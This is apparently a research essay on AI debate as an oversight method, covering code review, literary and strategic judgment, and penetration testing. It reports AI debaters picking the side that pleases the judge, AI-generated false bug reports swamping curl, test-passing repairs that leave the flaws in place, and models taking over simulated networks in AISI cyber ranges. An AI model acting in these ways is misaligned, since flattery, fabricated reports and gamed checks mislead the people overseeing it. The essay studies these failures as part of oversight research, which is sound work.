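An AI opponent in a debate about a codebase would have to find a failing test before it could present it as evidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how well current agents find bugs. They built 1,000 review tasks by tracing known bugs in 98 open-source projects to the changes that introduced them, and 800 more from two large private codebases. Each agent received the whole project and one change to review, without being told that the change contained a bug.

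The best agent, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks, up from a best of 47.7% in February 2026. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the private codebases, where 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Across all the open-source tasks, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. Bugs that require other files or running the program are close to whole-artifact flaws.

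The agents spent 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. They opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a comment in the code and the author's summary both described behaviour that the code lacked, and every model accepted them as true. An author in a debate would have a strong incentive to write such misleading comments.

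Running code sometimes exposed the flaw. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed code on them and reported that the code worked on only two of nine livestream pages. In another project, it installed the build tools and showed with one build that a required file was missing from the finished product, an omission like the missing inspection.

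Dividing the review among several agents had mixed results. When one GPT-5.6 Sol agent directed others to examine parts of the problem, they caught 3.7 percentage points fewer of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change. They caught 6.0 points more of the bugs that had escaped human review, at more than three times the cost. None of the agents had an opponent or had to prove a finding to a judge, so the benchmark measures only how well they find bugs.

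### Somebody has to say what the right output is

Every test contains a claim about what the program should do. In the crane example, the author might reply that the 3,000-pound limit applies only when the arm is fully extended, and that the crane can lift 4,500 pounds close in. If the job is close in, the program was right to allow the load, though for the wrong reason. The judge can settle this by checking the crane's specification, if one exists.

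Written expectations are often wrong or vague, even in standard benchmarks. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a public benchmark, had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous descriptions. Repairing the benchmark raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. The debates had helped reveal the problem, because debaters who disagreed about a solution were often reading the task differently. An opponent may therefore help expose gaps in the specification even when its arguments don't improve the verdict.

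Some tests compare two runs of a program, so they don't require knowing the right answer. For example, a program should calculate the same total cost for the plan's 300 steps whatever order it reads them in. If the total changes, the program has a fault. These tests miss faults that produce the same wrong answer in both runs.

A failing test can't show that a program is hard to read. In Yang and colleagues' data, human reviewers were notably better than agents at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain. A style checker can count the lines in each function, but it would pass a codebase of short functions with misleading names. The closest thing to a test would be to time newcomers making a routine change, but a judge would need results from many of them to tell whether delays came from confusing code or slow programmers.

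## Experiments: qualities with no agreed criteria, such as literary merit and sound strategy

Timing how long newcomers take to understand a codebase would give at least a rough measure of its readability. Nobody has a comparable measure for "this novel is lifeless" or "this strategy is unwise". An opponent can still point to parts of the work, but if nobody can state the standard those parts fail to meet, the judge cannot check whether they justify the verdict.

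### What a critic's reasons do

Philosophers of art have long disputed what critics achieve by pointing to features of a work. In "Critical Communication" (1949), Arnold Isenberg argued that they are giving directions for perceiving. A critic who praises a painting and mentions the wavelike outline of the figures in the foreground is telling viewers where to look and which parts to group together, so that they see the merit for themselves. Isenberg denied that the critic is relying on a hidden premise that any painting with such an outline is better for it, because nobody believes that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) summarises his account.

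Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, argued that people need taste to apply words such as "graceful", "balanced" and "tightly-knit", and that no list of plainly observable features is ever enough to prove that such a word fits. A pale, slim, gently curving vase may be delicate or insipid, and the typical features of the two are almost the same. A regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Words like "lazy" and "intelligent" work differently. Skill at chess can count towards intelligence but never against it, and with enough evidence of this kind nobody can reasonably deny that a person is intelligent.

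The calculation with twenty weak signs of an unwise plan assumed that each one always counts against the plan. But a night shift may be reckless in one plan and the only way to finish before the frost in another. If the rest of the plan determines whether a sign counts for or against it, the judge cannot add the signs up and has to see how they fit together.

Sibley accepted that observable facts can rule out a description. For example, a painting made only of a few pale blue and grey bars cannot be garish. Similarly, in a debate, if the author calls the schedule cautious and the opponent shows that no task has any slack, the judge can reject that description without any feel for strategy. However, refuting one piece of praise does not show that the whole strategy is unwise.

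For everything else, Sibley says that critics point out features, name the quality they want others to notice, use metaphors, repeat themselves, and ask how the work would look if one part were different. A debater could do most of this in writing. An opponent who finds a novel's dialogue lifeless might rewrite three lines and ask the judge to read both versions. If the judge notices no difference, the opponent has no further proof to offer.

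### A judge who cannot see the quality

Pointing out a quality in a work helps only a judge who can see it. Sibley imagines a man without taste who learns rules of thumb for calling things delicate. He often guesses right, but if someone told him that a clumsy object was delicate and invented an explanation, he could not detect the lie. A debate judge with no ear for prose is in the same position. Both debaters would offer fluent reasons, and software that confirmed every quote was genuine would not show the judge whose reasons were right.

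The problem is worse when the judge hasn't read the work. *Critical Reasoning and Critical Perception* (2006) points out that a person can understand an argument about an object that isn't there but cannot perceive the object. If a critic's case depends on the listener perceiving something in the work, the listener needs access to the work. A debater can quote a short poem in full, but cannot show the pacing of a 400-page novel by quoting passages.

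Page argues in *Aesthetic Communication* (2025) that somebody who has never heard a symphony can understand a remark such as "the symphony is graceful", as long as they know what gracefulness is. Remarks about what makes a work distinctive usually fail to communicate unless the hearer knows the work and can come to share the speaker's understanding of it. Page's example is the art historian T. J. Clark's account of a landscape by Poussin, in which the balance of the whole picture centres on a brightly lit woman on a path, set against a snake devouring a dead man. Someone who had not seen the picture would understand the words "balance" and "lit" but not grasp which balance Clark meant.

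Some philosophers think critics do rely on principles. Stephen Davies proposed principles that hold within one type of work, such as romantic symphonies. John Bender proposed tendencies, where a certain feature makes a work likely, but not certain, to be better. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that critics could learn such principles only by first recognising good works without them, and so don't need them. That objection has less force in a debate, because a judge without taste could borrow tendencies that people with taste have established, provided those people agree and the tendencies are strong enough to be useful.

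### How far expert readers agree

Experienced readers often disagree about the quality of writing. Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton had 53 readers from six professions sort 300 student essays into nine grades, using whatever standards they liked (*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, 1961). Ninety-four percent of the essays received at least seven of the nine grades.

Experts in a single field can disagree too. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about 170 papers to two separate committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. So if a debate judge disagrees with one expert about a paper's merit, that is only weak evidence that the judge was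 wrong.

Written standards do not necessarily produce agreement. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

AI judges have done poorly at assessing literary quality when given only general instructions. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten creative-writing experts to put 48 stories through 14 yes-or-no tests. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests and strongly on each story's total score. None of the language models that applied the same tests agreed with the experts better than chance. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Laban and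 Chien-Sheng Wu, covers 4,729 judgments of writing quality. Most leading models barely beat random guessing, while a model trained on such judgments reached 74% accuracy. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the best judges available now. They do suggest that a model can learn to judge quality better from examples of experts' choices than from instructions.

### Preferences that written criteria capture and miss

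Spangher and colleagues measured this difference on a much larger scale. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including coding, law, journalism and fiction, along with records of what people had done with them. These included merged code, accepted papers, prizes, citations and upvotes. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three ways of predicting which texts had succeeded:

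- Verifiable: programs that check the text, for example whether the tests that come with a code change pass.
- Articulable: the same programs plus criteria in words that a language model applies, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story.
- Full: a language model trained directly on the texts and their fates, with the criteria scores as extra information.

"Articulability gap" is the researchers' term for whatever the full model predicts beyond the criteria. They do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people share but struggle to put into words.

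Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though the shortfall exceeded 25% on some coding and mathematics tasks. They captured between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%, depending on the field. Even in mathematics, checks for correctness barely predicted which answer a questioner on a public forum would accept.

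The researchers score each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, eight criteria scored 0.607 and 144 scored 0.665, and the researchers estimate that adding more criteria would not raise the score above 0.668. The full model scored 0.79, so the 144 criteria captured about 57% of its improvement over guessing. But the full model's score fell towards 0.73 as the researchers removed cues unrelated to quality, and at that level the criteria would capture about 72%. The gap between the criteria and the full model looks real, but its size depends on this correction.

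The gap affects which text ranks first. In some tasks, people had chosen among several texts that answered the same prompt or question. Where the criteria and the full model ranked different texts first, the table shows how often people had chosen the full model's top-ranked text.

| What people chose | Odds that they chose the full model's favourite over the criteria's |
|---|---|
| Papers with many citations | 4.4 to 1 |
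| Papers accepted by a conference | 2.1 to 1 |
| Stories with many upvotes | 1.5 to 1 |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers selected for a spotlight talk | 1.3 to 1 |

To see what the criteria overlook, two people read 50 texts per task that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They found clear writing or a twist in many of them, and novelty in about a sixth. A passage is new only in comparison with everything written before it, so the author cannot show novelty by pointing to parts of the work, though the opponent can refute it by pointing to one earlier book that does the same thing.

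These results show the limits of criteria written in advance, which differ somewhat from the limits of debate. A criterion such as "rhythm holds" applies to every story, while a critic who follows Isenberg points to particular sentences in one story. A debater who did this well might therefore recover some of what the criteria miss, at least with a judge who can hear rhythm. The experiment involved no debaters, so it does not show how much they would recover.

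### Opposition in strategy groups

Management researchers began testing organised disagreement about strategy long before anyone proposed AI debate. In devil's advocacy, one side criticises a proposal without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a rival plan based on different assumptions. Cosier thought the rival plan might be unnecessary, since attacking the assumptions could bring the same benefit. Researchers usually compare the two methods with a consensus approach, in which the group discusses the problem until it agrees, or with an expert approach, in which the group works from an adviser's recommendation.

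The best-known experiment is by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*. Groups of business students read a case about a company, recommended a strategy and listed the assumptions behind it. Groups using either kind of built-in opposition produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, traced the difference to how well the groups used their members. Only the groups with built-in opposition did significantly better than their members' average.

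In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed middle managers over time instead of testing students once. In the experiments in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran companies in a computer game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than the other two methods, and its participants were the most satisfied, contrary to the earlier finding.

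*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the earlier results as conflicting. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, statistically pooled a disputed group of studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. His larger 1990 meta-analysis found a clearer advantage over the expert approach for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the research as showing that both methods beat the expert approach. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some opposition is better than none, but it is much less clear which kind is best.

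The outcome measures are the weakest part of this research. In the case studies, raters graded the written recommendations and nobody carried out the strategies, so the results depend on the raters' ability to recognise good strategy, which is itself in question. The raters may also have favoured reports that spelled out more assumptions, and both kinds of opposition are designed to bring assumptions out. Another group of studies avoided raters by asking participants to predict a number from several clues only loosely related to it. These tasks have right answers, but only because the experimenter chose the formula. Schweiger and Finger (1984) say in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* that the results of these studies may also have depended on the order in which participants saw the material.

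Unlike a debate judge, the members of these groups had the whole case in front of them, and they argued and decided together. The experiments therefore support having an opponent but provide no evidence that an opponent can convey the fault in a strategy to someone who sees only a few steps. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, reports an experiment in which a person who really held the minority view stimulated better thinking than a person who played the part. Most debate experiments assign debaters a side, so their debaters are more like the person playing the part.

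### Debates with no right answer

Researchers have hardly tested AI debate on subjective questions, partly because they cannot score a verdict when no answer is correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), by María Victoria Carro and co-authors, instead measured which side language models chose to defend and how well they argued. The researchers first recorded which side of each question a model favoured, then described a judge who leaned the other way and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. They were more persuasive when defending their original view, but the arguments against that view received higher quality ratings in direct comparisons.

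If a debater adapts to the judge's leanings, the judge learns little beyond what they already thought. This is a worry on questions of taste or strategy. On factual questions, an opponent can expose such flattery with a quote or a test, but there is no equivalent check on a flattering opinion about a novel's prose.

Judges also favoured the debater who spoke second. Carro and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 experiments by having both debaters write at the same time. In one of their tests, judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Winning one narrow point may therefore do little to change a judge's view of a larger matter, such as whether a strategy is wise, although the questions in this test were factual.

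### Comparing two works

One way to give such a debate a question with a checkable answer is to ask which of two works is better instead of whether one work is good. According to the research that Spangher and colleagues review, mathematicians agree about which proofs are beautiful but disagree when they rate a proof's beauty on a scale. Comparing two proofs does not require judges to share an idea of what a 6 means, as rating them does.

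In a debate, each side would defend one work and point to matching places in both. With two plans for the same building, the debaters could show how each plan handles a late delivery of steel. With two drafts of a novel, they could quote both versions of the scene in which the heroine learns of the second will. This also limits selective quotation, because a debater who picks the worst page of the other draft has to show the same scene from their own.

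Comparison cannot show whether either work is good enough, so a judge given two unwise plans will still approve one. Comparison also needs a second work on the same brief, which exists for competing bids but seldom for a finished novel or a ten-year-old codebase. Dialectical inquiry supplies one by having the opponent write a rival plan, but a plan written in a week may lose for reasons unrelated to the original's strategy. A judge who has read neither work still sees only the chosen passages, so a slow loss of momentum over 300 pages may not show in any pair of scenes.

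### Predicting a later verdict

The debaters could instead argue about what competent people would decide after studying the whole work, such as how many of nine experienced builders would reject the construction plan after two days with it. The organisers would convene a real panel for a random selection of cases and score the debaters and the judge against its vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' review of caffeine research used the same method for single exclusions. The method is useful here because the builders don't have to explain their verdict, so a flaw they can sense but not describe still counts.

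Panels are noisy, however. If 60% of experienced builders would reject the plan, a majority of a nine-person panel would still favour it about 27% of the time. The organisers would also need to pay nine people to read the whole work in every sampled case, which debate is supposed to avoid. A panel costs more to convene for a secret plan or a book that takes a month to read than for an essay.

Using the choices of ordinary readers or later scholars is cheaper, but those choices depend on more than merit. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts divided more than 14,000 people among separate copies of a music website where visitors could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the same song could succeed in one copy and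 fail in another. Experts' verdicts also do not always match later ones. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores for the accepted 2014 papers and the citations those papers later received. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that predict citations only partly match those that predict prizes.

Asking an author to predict upvotes also shifts the debate from a story's quality to its popularity. The author will argue that readers of this forum like surprise endings, which may be true and have no bearing on whether this ending is good. If developers trained an author on such predictions, it would learn to write what the panel likes.

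### Dated forecasts

Strategic claims have consequences, so debaters can turn them into dated forecasts. In a debate over whether the building strategy is unwise, the author might say there is an 80% chance that the foundations will be finished by 1 May, and the opponent might say 40%. If the crew misses the date, the odds shift by a factor of 3 towards the opponent, because the opponent gave a miss a 60% chance and the author only 20%. If the crew meets the date, the odds shift by a factor of 2 towards the author.

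One forecast is weak evidence of which side is right. If the opponent's percentages are correct and the two sides differ this much every time, it takes about eight independent forecasts, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the opponent's favor. If the two sides say 70% and 60% instead, it takes about 130. A single project rarely has that many independent milestones, since one wet spring can delay them all.

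The opponent would be most useful in choosing the milestones. The author will prefer dates that the project would meet under almost any strategy. The opponent should look for events that are likely only if the strategy is sound, such as the two trades that share a room in August both finishing on time. Choosing these events well requires an understanding of the whole plan, which the judge lacks, but the judge can check whether they happened on schedule.

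Forecasts can usually be checked only after the decision has been made. The client has to approve the plan before anyone pours the foundations, unless the contract allows approval in stages. The forecasts in a rejected plan are never tested, so the organisers would learn only about the plans that judges liked. Judges who rely on forecasts before they can be checked are trusting the debaters' skill at prediction, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts were less accurate than simple extrapolation from past trends.

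An outcome also doesn't prove whether the decision behind it was wise, because the weather can make a reckless construction schedule succeed or a careful one fail. No later event can show that a different strategy would have produced the same building for a million dollars less. For a novel, the only events to forecast are sales, reviews and prizes, so the debaters would again be predicting other people's verdicts.

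## Practice: penetration testing and chains of small weaknesses

A judge can check a claimed flaw more easily in a computer system than in a building or a novel, because an attack on the system either works or fails while the judge watches. Organisations have therefore hired people to attack their own systems for more than fifty years. In the early 1970s the US Air Force had a team try to break into Multics, a computer system that many users shared. Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) that the team succeeded. They thought Multics was better designed than its rivals but advised against opening it to users without clearance.

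In a modern penetration test, the client sets the scope, the dates and the starting point, and the testers attack within those limits and report what they reached. In debate terms, the tester is the opponent, and the judge is usually a manager who could not read the system's code in a year.

### How small weaknesses combine

In an exploit chain, each weakness gives the attacker what they need to use the next. Reviewers who rate weaknesses one at a time give a low severity rating to a weakness that only someone already inside the system could use, so every weakness in a chain can be rated low.

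A well-documented chain comes from a March 2012 contest in which Google offered prizes for taking over a computer through its Chrome browser. Chrome displays web pages inside a sandbox, a confined process that cannot access the rest of the computer. One winner, who used the name Pinkie Pie, escaped the sandbox by chaining six bugs, which were in various components of the browser according to Threatpost's *How to Break Google Chrome in Six Easy Steps*. Google published its analysis in Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012), and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google describes the winning hack at Pwnium* gives the order of the stages. The last column of the table is a reconstruction of how each stage would look to someone who reviewed only that component.

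| Part of the browser | What the attacker gained | Why it looks minor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preloading, which fetches a page before the user opens it | A special type of program ran on an ordinary web page | The browser confines such programs tightly |
| Graphics process | Control of that process | Ordinary pages can hardly reach the faulty code |
| Communication between processes | The graphics process could pose as one that displays pages | The attacker must already control the graphics process |
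| Extension manager, which handles add-ons | A foothold in a more powerful part of the browser | The attacker must already control a page process |
| Two further bugs | Escape from the sandbox | The attacker must already be in the extension manager |

Each row removes the obstacle listed in the last column of the next row. Someone who reviews the extension manager may reasonably assume that no attacker gets that far, but they can't check this by reading the extension manager because it depends on the graphics process and the preloader.

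Once somebody has assembled the chain, a judge who understands none of the six bugs can quickly verify the flaw by opening a web page and seeing a program start outside the sandbox. Google's engineers, who did understand the bugs, blocked the attack within 24 hours. Fixing any one bug breaks the chain, but the others may still work in a different chain until somebody fixes them too.

The contest's other winner, Sergey Glazunov, escaped the same browser by a different route. Pinkie Pie's chain relied on corrupting the graphics process's memory, but Glazunov's involved no memory corruption, according to Google's account in Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012). Softpedia's *The sophisticated attack relied on a number of bugs and poor implementations* (2012) puts the length of Glazunov's chain at about 14 bugs. If only one of the two had entered, Google might have closed that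 route and left the other open.

### What automated attackers find

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past ones. To get credit for a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing.

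Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the day of the announcement, counted 70 planted flaws and so gave lower percentages. A successful submission cost about $152 on average. The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 12 of them.

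About half of the planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that bombards software with altered inputs, and it found 34. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not, but 15 of those were in tasks that gave the system a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Because the contest awarded points for individual flaws, it is good evidence about finding bugs in large codebases but weak evidence about chaining weaknesses together.

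The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests chains of weaknesses directly with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI describes how the network's builders arranged weaknesses into a sequence of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the sequence.

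In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the sequence, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10.

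Long chains magnify small differences in skill. If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of attempts would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and finishing 60% would require 98.4%.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The models began with access to the network, could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Somebody had also designed the route they were following, so there was certain to be something to find.

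AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both newer models did in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

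Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions on these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection software but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A setup mistake in the router also let the models reach internal services that the designers had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The mistake makes the result less impressive as hacking, but it is a good example of a small weakness that survived a careful review of the whole design and became part of a route to the centre.

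### What a clean report leaves open

If AISI had tested Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had a clean report on a network that two other attackers could take over every time. A clean report describes one tester's attempt under one set of conditions, and other testers often find weaknesses that the first one missed.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examines more than 200 secret software vulnerabilities and estimates that outsiders independently discover only about 5.7% of such vulnerabilities within a year. These flaws were probably harder to find than most, because skilled attackers had thought them worth keeping. In January 2026 a large AI sweep of OpenSSL reported 12 vulnerabilities, and Agarwal's later campaign on the same code still found another.

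Bug bounties, which pay any outsider who reports a genuine flaw, exploit this variety. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Thomas Maillart and co-authors examined 35 bounty programmes and found that each researcher's chance of discovering another flaw in the same programme falls as they go on, so continued discoveries depend mainly on attracting new people.

The overlap between testers can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose Anna finds 20 flaws and Ben finds 15, with 5 on both lists. Ben found a quarter of Anna's flaws. If he also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are 60 in total. Anna and Ben have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain.

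The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When some are much harder, both testers find the easy ones, so the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. The method can be checked against the AI Cyber Challenge, where the organisers knew the true number. The fuzzer found 34 flaws and the seven systems found 54, with 32 in common. The formula gives 34 × 54 / 32, or about 57 flaws in total. Together they found 56, so the estimate would have left one flaw to find, when there were actually seven flaws left.

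Some of those seven lay in a program that processes PDF files. A shallow flaw there kept freezing the program, which stopped the search from reaching deeper ones. Limits on time and equipment also affected the results:

- One project produced about a terabyte of compiled files, which probably crashed two of the seven systems.
- The winning system allowed 30 minutes for repairing each flaw, and on the same project the build used up most of that time.
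- One flaw appeared only when the program ran a second time. Systems that tried their input once threw away a valid proof.

The scope of a penetration test can completely hide a chain of weaknesses. If a company tells its testers to leave the payroll supplier's login page alone, and the easiest route to the company's accounts goes through that page, the report will miss that route. Whoever sets the scope has to guess beforehand which parts don't affect one another, as does an organiser who divides an artifact among reviewers.

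### When claims are cheap

Opponents can also overwhelm the judge with false claims. Curl, a data-transfer tool maintained by volunteers, paid bounties for reports of security flaws until the end of January 2026. By then AI-generated reports had pushed the share of confirmed ones below 5%, so the volunteers had to disprove at least 19 reports for each real flaw. If disproving a report took an hour, they spent more than two working days on false reports for each real flaw before anyone started to repair it, while a false report might take its sender a few minutes.

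Stenberg had tried asking reporters to declare AI use, banning offenders and publicly shaming them. The project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says rewards give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Other programmes had the same problem. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

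The usual remedy is to require a demonstration with every report, so that the reporter has to prove the flaw and the judge only has to run the demonstration. In Agarwal's campaign, about 36 of some 171 suspected flaws survived review by other AI agents. A candidate also had to pass a test before disclosure, a rule prompted by the OpenSSL false alarm. The AI Cyber Challenge also reduced a system's points on a task when too many of its submissions were wrong. The team Theori had the second-highest score before these deductions and finished third.

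A judge who accepts only demonstrated flaws will miss real ones that are hard to trigger and will have no way to dismiss a false alarm. The contest included 13 automated warnings about the code, of which 8 were genuine and 5 were false. Three systems marked a warning as genuine mainly when they had an input that triggered it, and they never marked any warning as false. Two others relied on an AI model's judgment and classified 10 and 9 of the 13 correctly.

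A flaw can also remain after the attack that demonstrated it stops working. Zhang and colleagues had two AI programs repair the planted flaws and kept the repairs that passed every automatic check, including a test against the original attack. Experts who read these repairs found that 38% of one program's and 46% of the other's were still wrong. Some only capped the number of times a faulty loop could run. An author who answers an opponent's attack this way removes the evidence of the flaw without fixing it.

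Demonstrations don't help, either, when the reports are true but too numerous to fix. The Internet Bug Bounty has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software. HackerOne, which runs it, stopped taking submissions in March 2026 because flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. At curl, where false reports had been the problem, Stenberg has described the reports received since about March 2026 as "high quality chaos".

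### Chains in plans and novels

Plans can contain chains too. Suppose step 62 of the construction plan switches off the cellar pumps at weekends to save fuel. Step 147 stores the building's electrical switchgear in the cellar for ten days, until step 203 installs it. A replacement would take 16 weeks to arrive. An engineer checking each step separately would approve it, since a sound cellar can do without pumps for two days and a locked cellar is a sensible place to store equipment. Together, the steps mean that one wet weekend could flood the switchgear and delay the building by four months.

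The opponent can show the judge all three steps in a minute, but the judge can't run anything to check that the chain holds. The judge has to accept that heavy rain would flood the cellar within two days, that the water would ruin the switchgear, that nobody would move it in time, and that no other supplier is faster. If the judge is 90% sure of each of these and they are independent, the whole chain is only 66% likely to hold. The author can dispute any link, such as how fast the cellar floods. Running a working attack on a browser shows that every link holds, and the attacker chooses the input, so the attack doesn't depend on an event like heavy rain.

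Some of the security industry's rules don't depend on having a program to run, so they could also apply to debates about a novel. Organisers could lower an opponent's score for each complaint that the judge rejects, which would discourage a list of 200 complaints. They could require verified quotes for each complaint. They could also have two opponents search the same book independently, then compare the two lists of contradictions to estimate how many both missed. If both opponents were copies of one AI model, they would probably miss the same contradictions, and the estimate would be too low.

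Penalties for failed charges are only as reliable as the judge. If an opponent claims that a program has a flaw and the demonstration fails, everyone can see why the opponent is penalized. But if a judge with no ear for prose penalizes a fair complaint about dialogue, the opponent learns to stop making such complaints.

A mystery novel might have a murder that depends on a late train, a letter sent to the wrong address, a dog away at the vet and a key left in a coat. Readers would forgive any one of these coincidences. But if each had a one in five chance of happening and they were independent, all four would happen together one time in 625. The opponent can quote the four passages and point out that the murder needs them all. The author may reply that the murderer arranged for the dog and the key, and the judge can check whether the book supports that. But there is no test for how many coincidences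 a reader will forgive.

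## Practice: oral defenses and design reviews

A judge who can't test the coincidences in a mystery novel can still ask the novelist about them. A novelist who knows the whole plot should be able to explain, for example, why a character's dog had to be at the vet and what would go wrong later in the plot if it had stayed home. Examiners question doctoral candidates in the same way, and engineers question designers. They infer that an author who understands the whole work has probably made a sound one, but that inference may fail.

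### Questions that reach the whole

Asking what step 12 does tests only whether the author can look it up. A more useful question makes the author connect distant parts. For the construction plan, a judge might ask:

- What breaks if one part changes? "If the crane arrives two weeks late, which steps move?" The author has to trace every step that uses the crane, including steps 12 and 241.
- Why this choice and not the alternative? "Why hire one crane instead of two?" An author who compared them can say what the second would have cost and what it would have saved. An author who did not will give reasons that fit any building site.
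- What is the same fact, seen from another direction? The judge asks how many weeks of crane hire the budget covers, and later asks how long each step needs the crane. If the budget covers six weeks and the steps add up to seven, the plan is short of a week or has booked the crane twice.

The judge can compare six with seven without knowing anything about building. To assess the answer about the late crane, the judge needs a scheduling program or an opponent who has read the plan. The answer about the second crane is the hardest to assess, because a fluent author can make up a comparison on the spot.

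### How reliable oral examiners are

Medicine has the longest record of measuring oral examinations. For decades, the US National Board of Medical Examiners had doctors question candidates at a patient's bedside. Across about 10,000 of these examinations, the marks two examiners gave independently had a correlation below 0.25, as Maxine Papadakis recounts in *The Step 2 Clinical-Skills Examination* (2004). The board dropped the format in the 1960s.

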